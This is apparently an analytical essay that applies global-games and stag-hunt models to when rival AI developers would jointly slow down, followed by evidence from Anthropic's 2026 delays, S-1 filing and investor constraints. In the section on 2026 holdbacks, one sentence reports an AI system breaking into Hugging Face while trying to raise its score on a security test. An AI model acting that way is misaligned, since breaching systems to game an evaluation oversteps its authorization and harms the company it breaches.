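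The doubts also have to be about something the developers share. In the stag hunt paper, van Damme and Carlsson consider hunters who each have a small, independent chance of coming across a hare worth chasing. The equivalent for four developers might be that each has a 5% chance of receiving an offer so good that it would race whatever the others did. Suppose that slowing has a payoff of 1 if all four slow and 0 otherwise. If every developer without such an offer slows, the chance that a given developer's three rivals all slow is 0.95³, or about 86%. Slowing together therefore remains an equilibrium as long as the normal payoff from racing is no more than 0.86. When the four developers are instead slightly unsure about a payoff from racing that is common to all of them, they slow only if that payoff is below 0.25.

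Morris and Shin (2002) find a similar contrast in a model of a joint project, where each player's cost of contributing has a common part and a personal part. If everybody knows the common part, no cutoff strictly between the dominance regions is an equilibrium. In a large group, players can then predict exactly how many will contribute, and so whether the project will succeed. Those who could gain from success should all contribute if it will succeed, and none of them should if it won't.

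AI developers probably have both kinds of doubt, since acceleration affects all of them but each has its own investors and finances. Van Damme and Carlsson think the choice between the two models has to depend on the case. The argument for a single threshold is strongest if developers are mainly uncertain about how fast and how dangerous AI research has become, and weaker if they are mainly uncertain about one another's private circumstances.

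Real errors are not vanishingly small either. Morris and Yildiz (2019), in *Crises*, keep the noise at a fixed size and find that more than one choice can be reasonable over a range of conditions. A large shock can still leave only one reasonable choice. In their model, extreme changes that affect everyone are less rare than extreme changes that affect one player, so a player who sees a huge change attributes it to a common cause and can't tell whether its own reading is higher or lower than other people's. It then considers every rank almost equally likely, which leads it to the risk-dominant choice. For developers, this would mean that a sudden jump in acceleration to just above the threshold could make them slow down, while a gradual drift to the same level might leave them racing. If acceleration kept rising, they would eventually slow down however gradual the rise.

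### More than two developers

With n developers, one whose signal is at the cutoff is equally likely to have any of the n ranks. Van Damme and Carlsson explain this without any calculus. The errors all come from the same distribution, so no developer is more likely than another to have the smallest error, the second smallest, and so on. The number of others who slow is therefore equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or any other number up to n − 1, and each possibility has a probability of 1/n. If π(k, θ) now stands for the gain from slowing when k others slow, the threshold solves

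[π(0, θ*) + π(1, θ*) + … + π(n − 1, θ*)] / n = 0.

How the number of developers affects the threshold depends on who incurs the penalty. In the examples below, a developer that slows gains θ minus a penalty of at most L.

| Number of developers | Only a sole slower pays L | Penalty proportional to the share of others racing | Every slower pays L unless all slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | L/2 | L/2 | L/2 |
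| 3 | L/3 | L/2 | 2L/3 |
| 4 | L/4 | L/2 | 3L/4 |
| 10 | L/10 | L/2 | 9L/10 |

If the penalty falls only on a developer who slows alone, it is weighted by the probability that nobody else slows, 1/n, which is a half with two developers and a quarter with four. If the penalty is proportional to the share of others racing, a developer who slows in a group of four faces a penalty of L, 2L/3, L/3 or zero, each with a probability of one quarter. The average penalty is L/2 for any number of developers.

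In the last column, a single racing rival spoils the slowdown for everybody else, so each additional developer raises the threshold. The same reasoning explains the limit of one third for three developers in van Damme and Carlsson's model when everybody must join the slowdown. Slowing brings the payoff of 1 in only one of the three equally likely cases, the one in which both others slow.

Which column best fits the AI industry depends on how competition works. A company that loses some customers to each racing rival faces something like the proportional penalty. If any one rival could take a decisive lead by racing, the last column fits better. The first column fits only if two developers who slow down together are safe from all the others, which is hard to believe in a race for the most capable model.

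Many slowdowns would fall between these cases, needing most developers but not all. Morris and Shin (2002) use an example from a 2000 lecture by the economist Larry Summers, who asked his audience to imagine that they had each lent him $10. Lenders who stay earn $1 if he remains solvent and lose their $10 if he doesn't, while those who withdraw break even. He remains solvent as long as no more than a third withdraw. Summers thought the equilibrium in which everybody stays was much more robust under this condition than when a single withdrawal would ruin him. With a uniform belief, however, there is only a one-third chance that at least two-thirds of the lenders stay. Staying is then worth ⅓ × $1 − ⅔ × $10, a loss of about $6.33, so all of them withdraw.

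The equivalent rule for slowing is that the threshold is sL, where s is the share of a large group that has to join and L is what those who slow lose if too few do. For example, if a slowdown needs two-thirds of the developers, the threshold is two-thirds of L. Requiring fewer participants therefore lowers the threshold even if L stays the same.

### Unequal developers

So far, all the developers have had the same payoffs. *Global Games* (Oyama, 2024) describes van Damme and Carlsson's result for two developers whose payoffs differ. As the noise vanishes, the threshold approaches the point where the two developers' required probabilities add up to 100%, as in the risk-dominance test.

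The signals give a different reason from Harsanyi and Selten's for looking at the sum. Each developer has its own cutoff. When developer 1's signal is exactly at its cutoff, it can work out the chance that developer 2's signal is above developer 2's cutoff, and developer 2 can do the same in reverse. With a flat prior, these two chances always add up to 100%. If the reluctant developer needs 70% confidence at the threshold, the other must be willing to act on 30%, and the reluctant one's cutoff has to be slightly higher. The gap between the cutoffs shrinks as the noise does, so with little noise, two developers with very different stakes would switch at almost the same acceleration level.

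Differences in the quality of information also need not change the threshold if the players' payoffs are equal. Morris and Shin (2000) analyze a three-player game in which two players have far more precise signals than the third. The penalty for acting is 0 if both other players act, z if one does and 1 if neither does, where z is between 0 and 1. The threshold is (1 + z)/3, the same as if all three signals were equally precise.

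David Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that when three or more players have different payoffs, a unique outcome still emerges as the noise vanishes, under conditions much like the ones above. But which outcome it is can depend on how the errors are distributed. Oyama reproduces a summary by Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann that lists an example with only three players and two choices each. Morris and Shin mention a currency-crisis model with one large trader and many small ones, in which the result depends on whether the large trader or the small ones are better informed. There are more than two frontier developers, and they are unequal, so predicting when they would switch could require knowing how accurately each one measures acceleration, as well as what each would lose by slowing alone.

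## How far does a wider gap move the threshold?

When two identical developers have tiny private errors, both switch to slowing at the acceleration level where the gain from slowing together, a − d, begins to exceed the lone-slowing gap, c − b. A wider gap therefore raises the threshold. The size of the increase depends on what makes up the gap and on how quickly racing becomes more dangerous, so the four payoffs now need a commercial interpretation.

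### A market, an investor penalty and a catastrophe

Suppose two identical developers split a market worth V equally. If only one slows, it loses a share s of the whole market, worth sV, to its rival. Investors also punish the developer that slows alone, perhaps through a lower valuation or more expensive capital, which costs it a further k. If both slow or both race, the market stays evenly split and investors punish neither.

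Racing also adds danger. If both developers race, they add a probability x to the chance of a catastrophe, and x rises with the acceleration level θ. If only one races, it adds fx, where f is the fraction of the danger that comes from the first racer. A catastrophe costs each developer K, its private catastrophe loss. (Here x is a probability and k a cost, not the signal and the cutoff of the earlier examples.)

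| This developer's payoff | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It slows** | a = V/2 | b = V/2 − sV − k − fxK |
| **It races** | c = V/2 + sV − fxK | d = V/2 − xK |

Most of these elements have a precedent in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy gets the value of the market, minus the second player's share, its own investment, and the expected loss from a global catastrophe. Players in that model decide when to deploy. The table keeps the market and the catastrophe but reduces the decision to a single choice.

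The numbers below are invented. Let V = 1,000, s = 0.1, k = 40, K = 500 and f = 0.6. Let the danger from joint racing be x = 0.1(θ − 1), which is zero when there is no speed-up (θ = 1) and rises by ten percentage points with each unit of θ. A developer that slows down alone then loses 100 of its original 500 in market value, and another 40 through its investors.

At θ = 5, x is 40%. Each developer gets 500 if both slow and 300 if both race. If only one slows, it gets 240 and its rival gets 480. This is a stag hunt because each developer does better by matching its rival, getting 500 rather than 480 if the rival slows and 300 rather than 240 if the rival races. But a developer should slow only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will, so both race.

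### Why lost share counts twice

Subtracting b from c gives the lone-slowing gap:

c − b = 2sV + k.

The catastrophe term fxK has dropped out, because a lone racer endangers both developers equally. The gain from slowing together is a − d = xK. The threshold θ* is therefore the acceleration level at which

xK = 2sV + k.

With the base numbers, the right side is 240. This requires x = 0.48, which gives a threshold of 5.8.

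Market share counts twice because racing wins sV from a rival that slows, and slowing loses sV to a rival that races. A developer at the threshold considers the two cases equally likely, so it gives both amounts the same weight. The investor penalty counts once because it arises only if the developer slows while its rival races. Losing one percentage point of the market to its rival therefore leaves a developer 10 worse off but moves the threshold as much as an investor penalty of 20.

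Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, found the same structure in a model of war. In each period, two armed groups each get a slightly noisy signal of the value of peace and decide whether to attack. Each group has a predatory motive, which is its gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, and a preemptive motive, which is the loss it would avoid by attacking an opponent that is also attacking. If the value of peace is common knowledge, peace is possible whenever neither group has a predatory motive. If the signals are private and the groups are equally strong, peace is possible only when the sum of the two motives is negative, even if the signals are almost perfect.

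The developers' predatory motive is c − a, or sV − fxK, and their preemptive motive is d − b, or sV + k − (1 − f)xK. The two motives add up to 2sV + k − xK, which is negative only above θ*. At θ = 5 the predatory motive is −20, so neither developer wants to exploit a rival that slows, but the preemptive motive is +60, which keeps both racing.

Each motive also marks one edge of the coordination region. Joint slowing becomes an equilibrium at θ = 4.33, where the predatory motive reaches zero. At θ = 8.0, the preemptive motive also reaches zero, and slowing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The fraction f affects both edges but not the threshold between them. However, the argument for a single threshold requires an upper edge, and there is none if f is 1.

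### Market share and investors move different things

If the share lost by slowing alone is 5% instead of 10%, the gap shrinks from 240 to 140 and θ* falls from 5.8 to 3.8. The edges of the coordination region also fall, to 2.67 and 5.5, because a smaller transfer weakens both motives.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report an effect in the same direction for states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In their model, a state pauses if an uncontrolled system would do enough harm, and how much is enough depends on whether its rival is pausing or racing. Both thresholds fall when winning the race brings a smaller advantage. In the range they call "Trust", each state would do whatever the other does, and they leave it to diplomacy and signals of intent to determine whether both pause or both race.

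In the other direction, there may be no threshold. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that the second mover's market share will be close to zero. In the worked example, that would mean s = 0.5 and a gap of 1,040. A developer loses only 500 even if catastrophe is certain, so racing would be risk-dominant at every acceleration level. With the other numbers unchanged, slowing can become risk-dominant only if a developer that slows alone loses less than 23% of the market.

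With s back at 10%, raising the investor penalty from 40 to 100 widens the gap to 300 and raises θ* to 7.0. The lower edge stays at 4.33, because a developer that is certain its rival will slow expects no penalty. Investors can therefore prolong a race between two companies that would each gladly keep to a joint slowdown. The upper edge moves to 11, the highest level the model allows, because joint racing there makes catastrophe certain. With a slightly larger penalty, there would be no level at which slowing alone is the better choice.

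Since the investor penalty acts only through what each developer expects of the other, protection against it can work without anyone claiming it. Morris and Shin describe this effect in a model of currency crises, where a central bank that acquires more reserves makes an attack on its currency less likely. When speculators' errors are very small, the whole effect comes from the change in their behaviour, not from the extra reserves defeating attacks that take place. A credible promise to compensate a lone slower might work the same way if the rival also knew of it.

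Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that when the value of peace is common knowledge, the prospect of peacekeepers arriving late makes peace harder to sustain, because it makes war less terrible for the side that starts it. When each group has only a private signal of that value, the same prospect may help, because it also reduces what a group loses if it stays peaceful and its opponent attacks. Compensating a developer that slows down alone would be simpler, because it wouldn't make racing more attractive.

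### Where the lost share goes, and what joint slowing costs

In the example so far, the rival gains every customer that the lone slower loses. Some customers might go to a third company instead. For example, a business that pays extra for the best model might settle for a cheap open-weight model once its supplier falls behind. If all the lost share went to third parties, a developer that raced alone would win nothing from the rival. The gap would be sV + k, or 140, and θ* would be 3.8. If a fraction r of the lost share went to the rival, the gap would be (1 + r)sV + k.

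This assumes that customers leave only when their supplier falls behind the other developer. If third parties keep racing and take the same share from any developer that slows, each developer also loses sV when both slow. The gap is still 140, but the gain from joint slowing falls from xK to xK − sV, and the threshold returns to 5.8. Outside companies then make a slowdown by two companies harder to start, even if the two trust each other more than before.

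Joint slowing may also have a cost of its own. If both developers slow, new products and their revenue arrive later. Suppose this costs each of them g. When only one slows, its rival supplies the products on time, and the slower developer's loss is already part of sV. The delay cost then reduces a and leaves the other payoffs alone, so the threshold condition becomes

xK = 2sV + k + g.

A delay cost of 60 raises θ* to 7.0, just as 60 more in investor penalties did. Unlike the penalties, it gives a developer a reason to race even if it can trust its rival completely, so joint slowing becomes an equilibrium only at 6.33. If g were added to the lone slower's other losses, the delay cost would be counted twice.

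| Case | Both are better off slowing above | Joint slowing is an equilibrium from | Switching threshold θ* | Slowing is best whatever the rival does above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base numbers | 1 | 4.33 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Lone slower loses 5% of the market | 1 | 2.67 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Investor penalty of 100 | 1 | 4.33 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Third parties take the share of a lone slower | 1 | 1 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
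| Third parties take share from any slower | 3 | 4.33 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Joint slowing costs each developer 60 | 2.2 | 6.33 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

The fourth case is a little fragile because the argument from private signals requires some level of acceleration at which racing is best whatever the rival does. No such level exists in this case, since joint slowing is an equilibrium from the first speed-up, but even a very small delay cost would restore one.

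### The general sensitivity

In all these cases a developer slows if (a − d) − (c − b) is positive. Call this difference the net gain from slowing. A change that widens the gap without affecting a or d moves the threshold by

change in θ* ≈ change in the gap ÷ increase in the net gain per unit of θ.

In the worked example, the net gain rises by 50 per unit of θ, because each unit adds ten percentage points to the probability of losing 500. Raising the investor penalty by 60 therefore raises the threshold by 60/50, or 1.2. Halving the lost share narrows the gap by 100 and lowers the threshold by 2. In the simpler example, the net gain was 2θ − L, which rises by two per unit of θ, so an extra unit of the lone penalty L raised the threshold by only half a unit.

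The threshold moves most when danger rises slowly. If each unit of θ added five percentage points of danger instead of ten, the base threshold would be 10.6, and the same increase in the investor penalty would move it by 2.4 instead of 1.2, because acceleration would have to increase further before the extra danger offset the extra penalty.

Developers switch at the same probability of catastrophe however long acceleration takes to produce it. That probability is the gap divided by K, which is 48% in the base case and 60% with the larger investor penalty. These probabilities are very high because the invented K is only half the value of the market.

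The formula is only approximate when the relationship is curved. If x = 0.01(θ − 1)², for example, danger builds slowly at first and then faster, and the base threshold becomes 7.9. Widening the gap by 60 raises the threshold by 0.82, while narrowing it by 60 lowers the threshold by 0.93. So if danger accelerates like this, making the lone slower's position safer moves the threshold slightly more than making it worse by the same amount.

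In models of currency crises, the threshold shifts in the same way. In Yildiz's version, the threshold is where the expected gain from attacking equals the transaction cost, and a change in that cost moves the threshold further when the gain curve is flatter. Morris and Shin add that the effect on the probability of a crisis depends on how likely the state is to fall near the threshold. For AI developers, moving the threshold from 5.8 to 7.0 would make no difference if acceleration stalled at 3.

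A wider gap may also make little difference if acceleration is growing quickly. If θ grows by one unit a year, it takes over 14 months to rise from 5.8 to 7.0, and the developers race throughout. If θ doubles every year, the same rise takes a little over three months.

In a model where companies choose how fast to go, not just whether to race, a change in incentives can produce a proportionally larger change in speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much computing power competing labs devote to capability research during a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. Each lab has a hurdle, the reduction in danger that would make it accept one more month of delay. With two labs, the hurdle is 5.0% a month and each lab puts 11% of its computing power into capability research. With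 three, the hurdle is 8.3% and the share is 50%. The hurdle rises by two-thirds while the share more than quadruples, because over this range the safety value of a month's delay changes only slowly with the amount of research.

Gan also varies how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the market. Halving that advantage lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 29 and lowers the catastrophe probability from 75% to 49%. Doubling it shortens the takeoff only to about 15 months, because the labs then reach the most research the model allows. These are also scenario numbers, because Gan takes the 50% research share as given and chooses the strength of competition that would produce it.

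### Better for both, but not yet chosen

In the base case, both developers would be better off slowing together at any θ above 1, because they lose nothing if both slow, whereas racing together adds danger. But they race until θ reaches 5.8. This comparison counts only the developers' own payoffs. Customers might lose from a delay, and a catastrophe would harm far more people than those at the two companies.

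Morris and Shin draw the same contrast in their investment example, where the threshold is ½ but investing together would be efficient from 0. At ½, each player gains ½ if both invest, and a player who invests alone loses ½ compared with staying out. Without the penalty for investing alone, the players would switch at 0.

The efficient point is where a − d reaches zero, and the threshold is where it reaches the gap. If a − d rises steadily with θ, the wedge between them is the gap at the threshold divided by the increase in a − d per unit of θ. The wedge is 240/50, or 4.8, in the base case, and ½ in Morris and Shin's. A delay cost of 60 moves the efficient point to 2.2 and the threshold to 7.0, but the wedge is still 4.8 because the gap hasn't changed.

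In the base case, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma over most of the wedge, from θ = 1 to θ = 4.33, and reassurance can't resolve it. Doubt about the rival keeps them racing only from 4.33 to 5.8. In Morris and Shin's example, doubt accounts for the whole wedge, because investing together becomes an equilibrium at the same point where it becomes efficient.

Gan measures a similar difference, between the 8.3% hurdle of three competing labs and the 0.25% hurdle of labs bound by a common rule. Competition for the market accounts for 7.5 percentage points of it. A lab that arrives early takes part of its chance of winning from the others, whereas a common rule that delays everyone leaves the prize as large as before. The remaining half a percentage point arises because each lab counts only its own share of the losses its speed may cause. The two forces reinforce each other, so their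 contributions to the probability of catastrophe are harder to separate. Removing competition first eliminates about 91% of the difference in that probability between racing and a common rule, but removing it when each lab already counts all the hazard its own research adds eliminates only 39%.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each lab gains as much as before by going faster. In the worked example, an agreement of that kind might reduce x but would leave s and k unchanged. Developers would then race to a higher acceleration level, but still only until x reached 48%.

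All of this assumes that each developer chooses once, without seeing what the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and adjust their speeds continuously, which removes much of the prisoner's dilemma. A firm that breaks a joint slowdown sets off a race at once, so it can't keep the customers it hoped to win. If the firms start level and their capabilities are no further ahead than safety work can support, they can sustain a joint slowdown as soon as it is worth more to them than a permanent race.

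Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of risk. At low risk the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, and at high risk permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both are possible, and the model doesn't determine which occurs. This middle range widens downwards as a rival's progress cuts more into a firm's profit, so fiercer competition makes a slowdown possible at lower risk. A larger s has the opposite effect in the worked example. When a rival responds immediately, a firm wins no customers from that rival by racing, and stronger competition only makes a permanent race less profitable.

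Racing persists in the middle range even when slowing alone costs very little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead considers slowing until its rival catches up, knowing that the rival will race regardless. Slowing would reduce the value of the firm's future profits by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make it race.

Their result also depends on how soon a firm can detect that its rival has sped up. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can break the slowdown and build a lead before anyone responds. At intermediate risk, a joint slowdown lasts only if firms detect a breach soon enough. The single-choice example is therefore most realistic for developers that could race for months on internal models before their rivals found out.

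## What does slowing alone cost in market position and investor support?

In the worked example, a developer that slows alone loses 10% of the market and incurs an investor penalty equal to 8% of what it would get if both developers slowed. Both figures were invented. Most of the evidence about the real costs comes from Anthropic, which held back several times in 2026 and published its finances that October to sell shares to the public. Its S-1 registration filing covers how easily customers can leave, how much computing power the company has promised to buy, and what some of its backers can do if growth falters.

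### What developers held back in 2026

Developers slowed in several ways during the year. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, citing the model's hacking ability, and it put a model of the same class on general sale on 9 June. In the summer OpenAI paused its model training after an AI system broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a security test. Altman said the incident forced the pause, Axios reported. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead.

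At the end of November, Amodei described the steps Anthropic was taking on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had already paused model launches and had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that improves later models. Each of these three steps would cost a company money in a different part of its business.

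| Step | What it holds back | What can continue | Where a loss would first appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing or restricting a release | Sales of a finished model | Research, including research that uses the model | Current revenue |
| Delaying pretraining | The next model | Sales, and research on better methods | Revenue after the next release |
| Waiting before using a model for capabilities research | The model's help in building its successors | Sales of the model, and safety research | Later models |

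The length of a delay can be a poor measure of how much progress a developer loses. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is about half the lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that delaying training by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from a model built by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and he thinks it is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, and a training run that starts in January can use what researchers have learned by then.

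Both figures could be right. Customers might get the next model six weeks late, while Anthropic's research falls only a few days behind. The product delay probably matters more for market share in the short run, because customers compare the products they can buy. The research delay matters more if the main prize is a lasting lead in AI research.

In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the takeoff. It postpones the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait is shorter than the training delay, but it applies again to each new AI model. Häggström (2026) still considers this far too little in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement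 from extremely capable AI, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days at most.

Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company. Lifland expects that to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, roughly four times the effect of the 14-day wait. Anthropic would accept a longer wait for everyone than it will adopt alone, which fits its argument that slowing alone would put it at a disadvantage. The shorter wait could also reflect ordinary caution about an untried rule, since Amodei describes it as an experiment.

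None of these cases shows clearly what happens to a developer that slows while its rivals race. Companies are more likely to hold back when they have little to lose by it, and rivals were sometimes slowing as well. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) estimated that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic's position in November was closer to joint slowing than to slowing alone, and its results are better evidence about a than about b.

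Temporary measures also give rivals little to rely on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions.

### How quickly can customers leave?

Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on how much they use its models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

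At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so the contracted amount equaled less than two months of sales at that pace.

That is a limit on how fast customers could leave, but it is weak evidence of how many would. A business that has built Claude into its accounting or programming tools has to test a replacement before it switches. Anthropic is also trying to keep customers by offering lower prices in exchange for multi-year deals that they can't cancel and that require a minimum spend. More such deals would reduce s, the share of the market that a developer loses by slowing alone, although the discounts also cost money.

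Sales of Anthropic's other models more than doubled in the second quarter, even though the company kept Mythos Preview off general sale for about two months of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter growth at 45% over three months. Combined with Kahn's first-half total of $16.28 billion, this implies that revenue rose nearly 150%, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to about $11.6 billion in the second. A general release might have brought in more, but these totals can't show how much.

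The third quarter was weaker, and Mowshowitz thinks the quality of the models was one reason. He says people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions data-retention problems with another Anthropic model, Fable, and claims that customers use less AI at that time of year. Growth rates also usually fall as a company gets bigger. Even so, Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5 billion that quarter, when many users thought it had fallen behind its rivals.

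Slipping behind for a few months thus seems to slow growth before it reduces sales, at least while the whole market is expanding this fast. The comparison between the quarters also suggests that customers care about how the models on sale compare, and much less about unreleased ones. If so, a leader can hold back a finished model at little risk until a rival overtakes the one it already sells, but a developer that is level with its rivals has no lead to protect it.

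Faster progress makes the margin smaller. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports an estimate by the nonprofit METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks of work produces as much progress as three months did a year before. The worked example kept s fixed as acceleration rose. If each week of delay loses a developer more customers as acceleration rises, the lone-slowing gap widens as the danger grows, and developers switch to slowing later than the example implies.

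### How fixed commitments make a short delay expensive

Anthropic depends heavily on other companies for its computing power. The November version of its filing reports $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, or about $8 billion every six weeks.

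Anthropic can't avoid most of these bills by using less capacity. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The payments begin only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so they would start later if a data centre were late, but not if Anthropic delayed a model.

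Anthropic owes the $8 billion whether it slows or races, so the money isn't a cost of a six-week delay. But the commitments make any loss of revenue more damaging, because costs can't fall along with sales.

As an illustration, suppose a lone slowdown delays Anthropic's entire revenue path by six weeks, and that revenue would otherwise grow by 10% a month. The analyst Jeff Pu expected roughly that growth for November, according to 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Revenue at any later date would then be about 12% lower than without the slowdown. The table applies that loss to the third quarter, when Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11%.

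| $ billion | No slowdown | 12% less revenue, costs fall in proportion | 12% less revenue, costs stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.80 | 14.73 | 14.73 |
| Costs | 14.95 | 13.11 | 14.95 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 1.85 | 1.62 | −0.22 |

The delay would cut profit by an eighth if costs could fall with revenue, but with fixed costs it turns the profit into a small loss.

This is close to a worst case, since it assumes that all growth depends on the next model and that Anthropic can't cut any costs. If the revenue path moved back by only three days, the top of Lifland's range for dangerous capabilities, revenue would be about 1% lower and profit would fall by less than a tenth, even with every cost fixed.

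A company that slows its capabilities research can shift some of its computing capacity to serving customers or to safety work, which recovers part of the cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, compared with $2.4 billion to serve its customers. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the time and machines for later stages of training. If so, very little capacity would sit idle, but the delay would also be less of a slowdown than it sounds.

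Anthropic is not short of cash either. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the company went public, enough to cover nearly two years of obligations at the coming year's rate. The share sale then raised another $81 billion, according to ABC News.

A year without a competitive new model might disrupt Anthropic's plan to meet its commitments through rapid revenue growth, though a delay of weeks would not. Its annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. If revenue stayed at that level for a year, the obligations due in that year would take 87% of it. Those obligations would then rise to an average of more than $100 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow.

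### What can investors do about it?

Outside shareholders have little formal power to stop Anthropic from slowing down. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Mowshowitz writes that a special class of shares will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. The founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which takes control once enough founders have left. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon has capped its stake at 12% and that Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

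Mowshowitz is not reassured by the trust, which he thinks looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The structure protects managers whether or not they want to slow down.

Investors can still provide less money or charge more for it. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. This is the clearest known example of an investor penalty, k, that slowing down alone could trigger, because a developer that lost customers to a rival could also miss its targets. The penalty would be less than $30 billion, since Anthropic could look for the money elsewhere. If the replacement funding cost an extra five percentage points a year, a figure invented for illustration, the penalty would be $1.5 billion a year.

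A slowdown could also add interest on the $42 billion of notes that pay for Anthropic's chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which compounds instead of requiring cash payments, so delaying repayment of the full amount by six weeks would add about $0.4 billion. Sums like these are small for a company with $81 billion in annual revenue, so if k is large, most of it must come from what investors come to believe about the company's future.

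Anthropic has given investors reason to worry about a slowdown. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The 14-day wait restricts that activity. He also finds that Anthropic told investors it would accept independent evaluators unilaterally, but that other forms of pacing would have to apply across the industry.

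Companies have legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong, so the risk warnings in a share filing are a weak guide to how large the risks are. Anthropic's warnings run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One is that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety, so that it sounds as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, Anthropic's managers expected investors to dislike such costs.

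Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly two months after Amodei first called for a slowdown. The shares sold at $83 each, above the expected range and at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). But this doesn't show that investors would let Anthropic slow down alone, because Mowshowitz reads the filing available to them as ruling out most unilateral slowing. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had pointed out in September that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale. Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be reconciled, and so doesn't trust the industry to restrain itself.

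### How did the market react to the delay?

Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. They closed that day at $106.45, up 15.9%. A large investor penalty should have pushed the price down.

However, the shares had begun to recover before Amodei's essay appeared. They jumped 10.98% on the Friday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays from Reuters that they had fallen below their $83 issue price the week before the news and were up about 8% in early trading after it. 金融界 attributed Monday's early rise to rumours of better-than-expected November revenue and to Pu's forecast, and did not mention the delay.

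The wider market explains little of the jump. The Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of shares on the same exchange, rose only 1.45% on the Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Economists who study announcements usually compare a share's movement with its normal behaviour, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six sessions before that day, far too few to establish what was normal.

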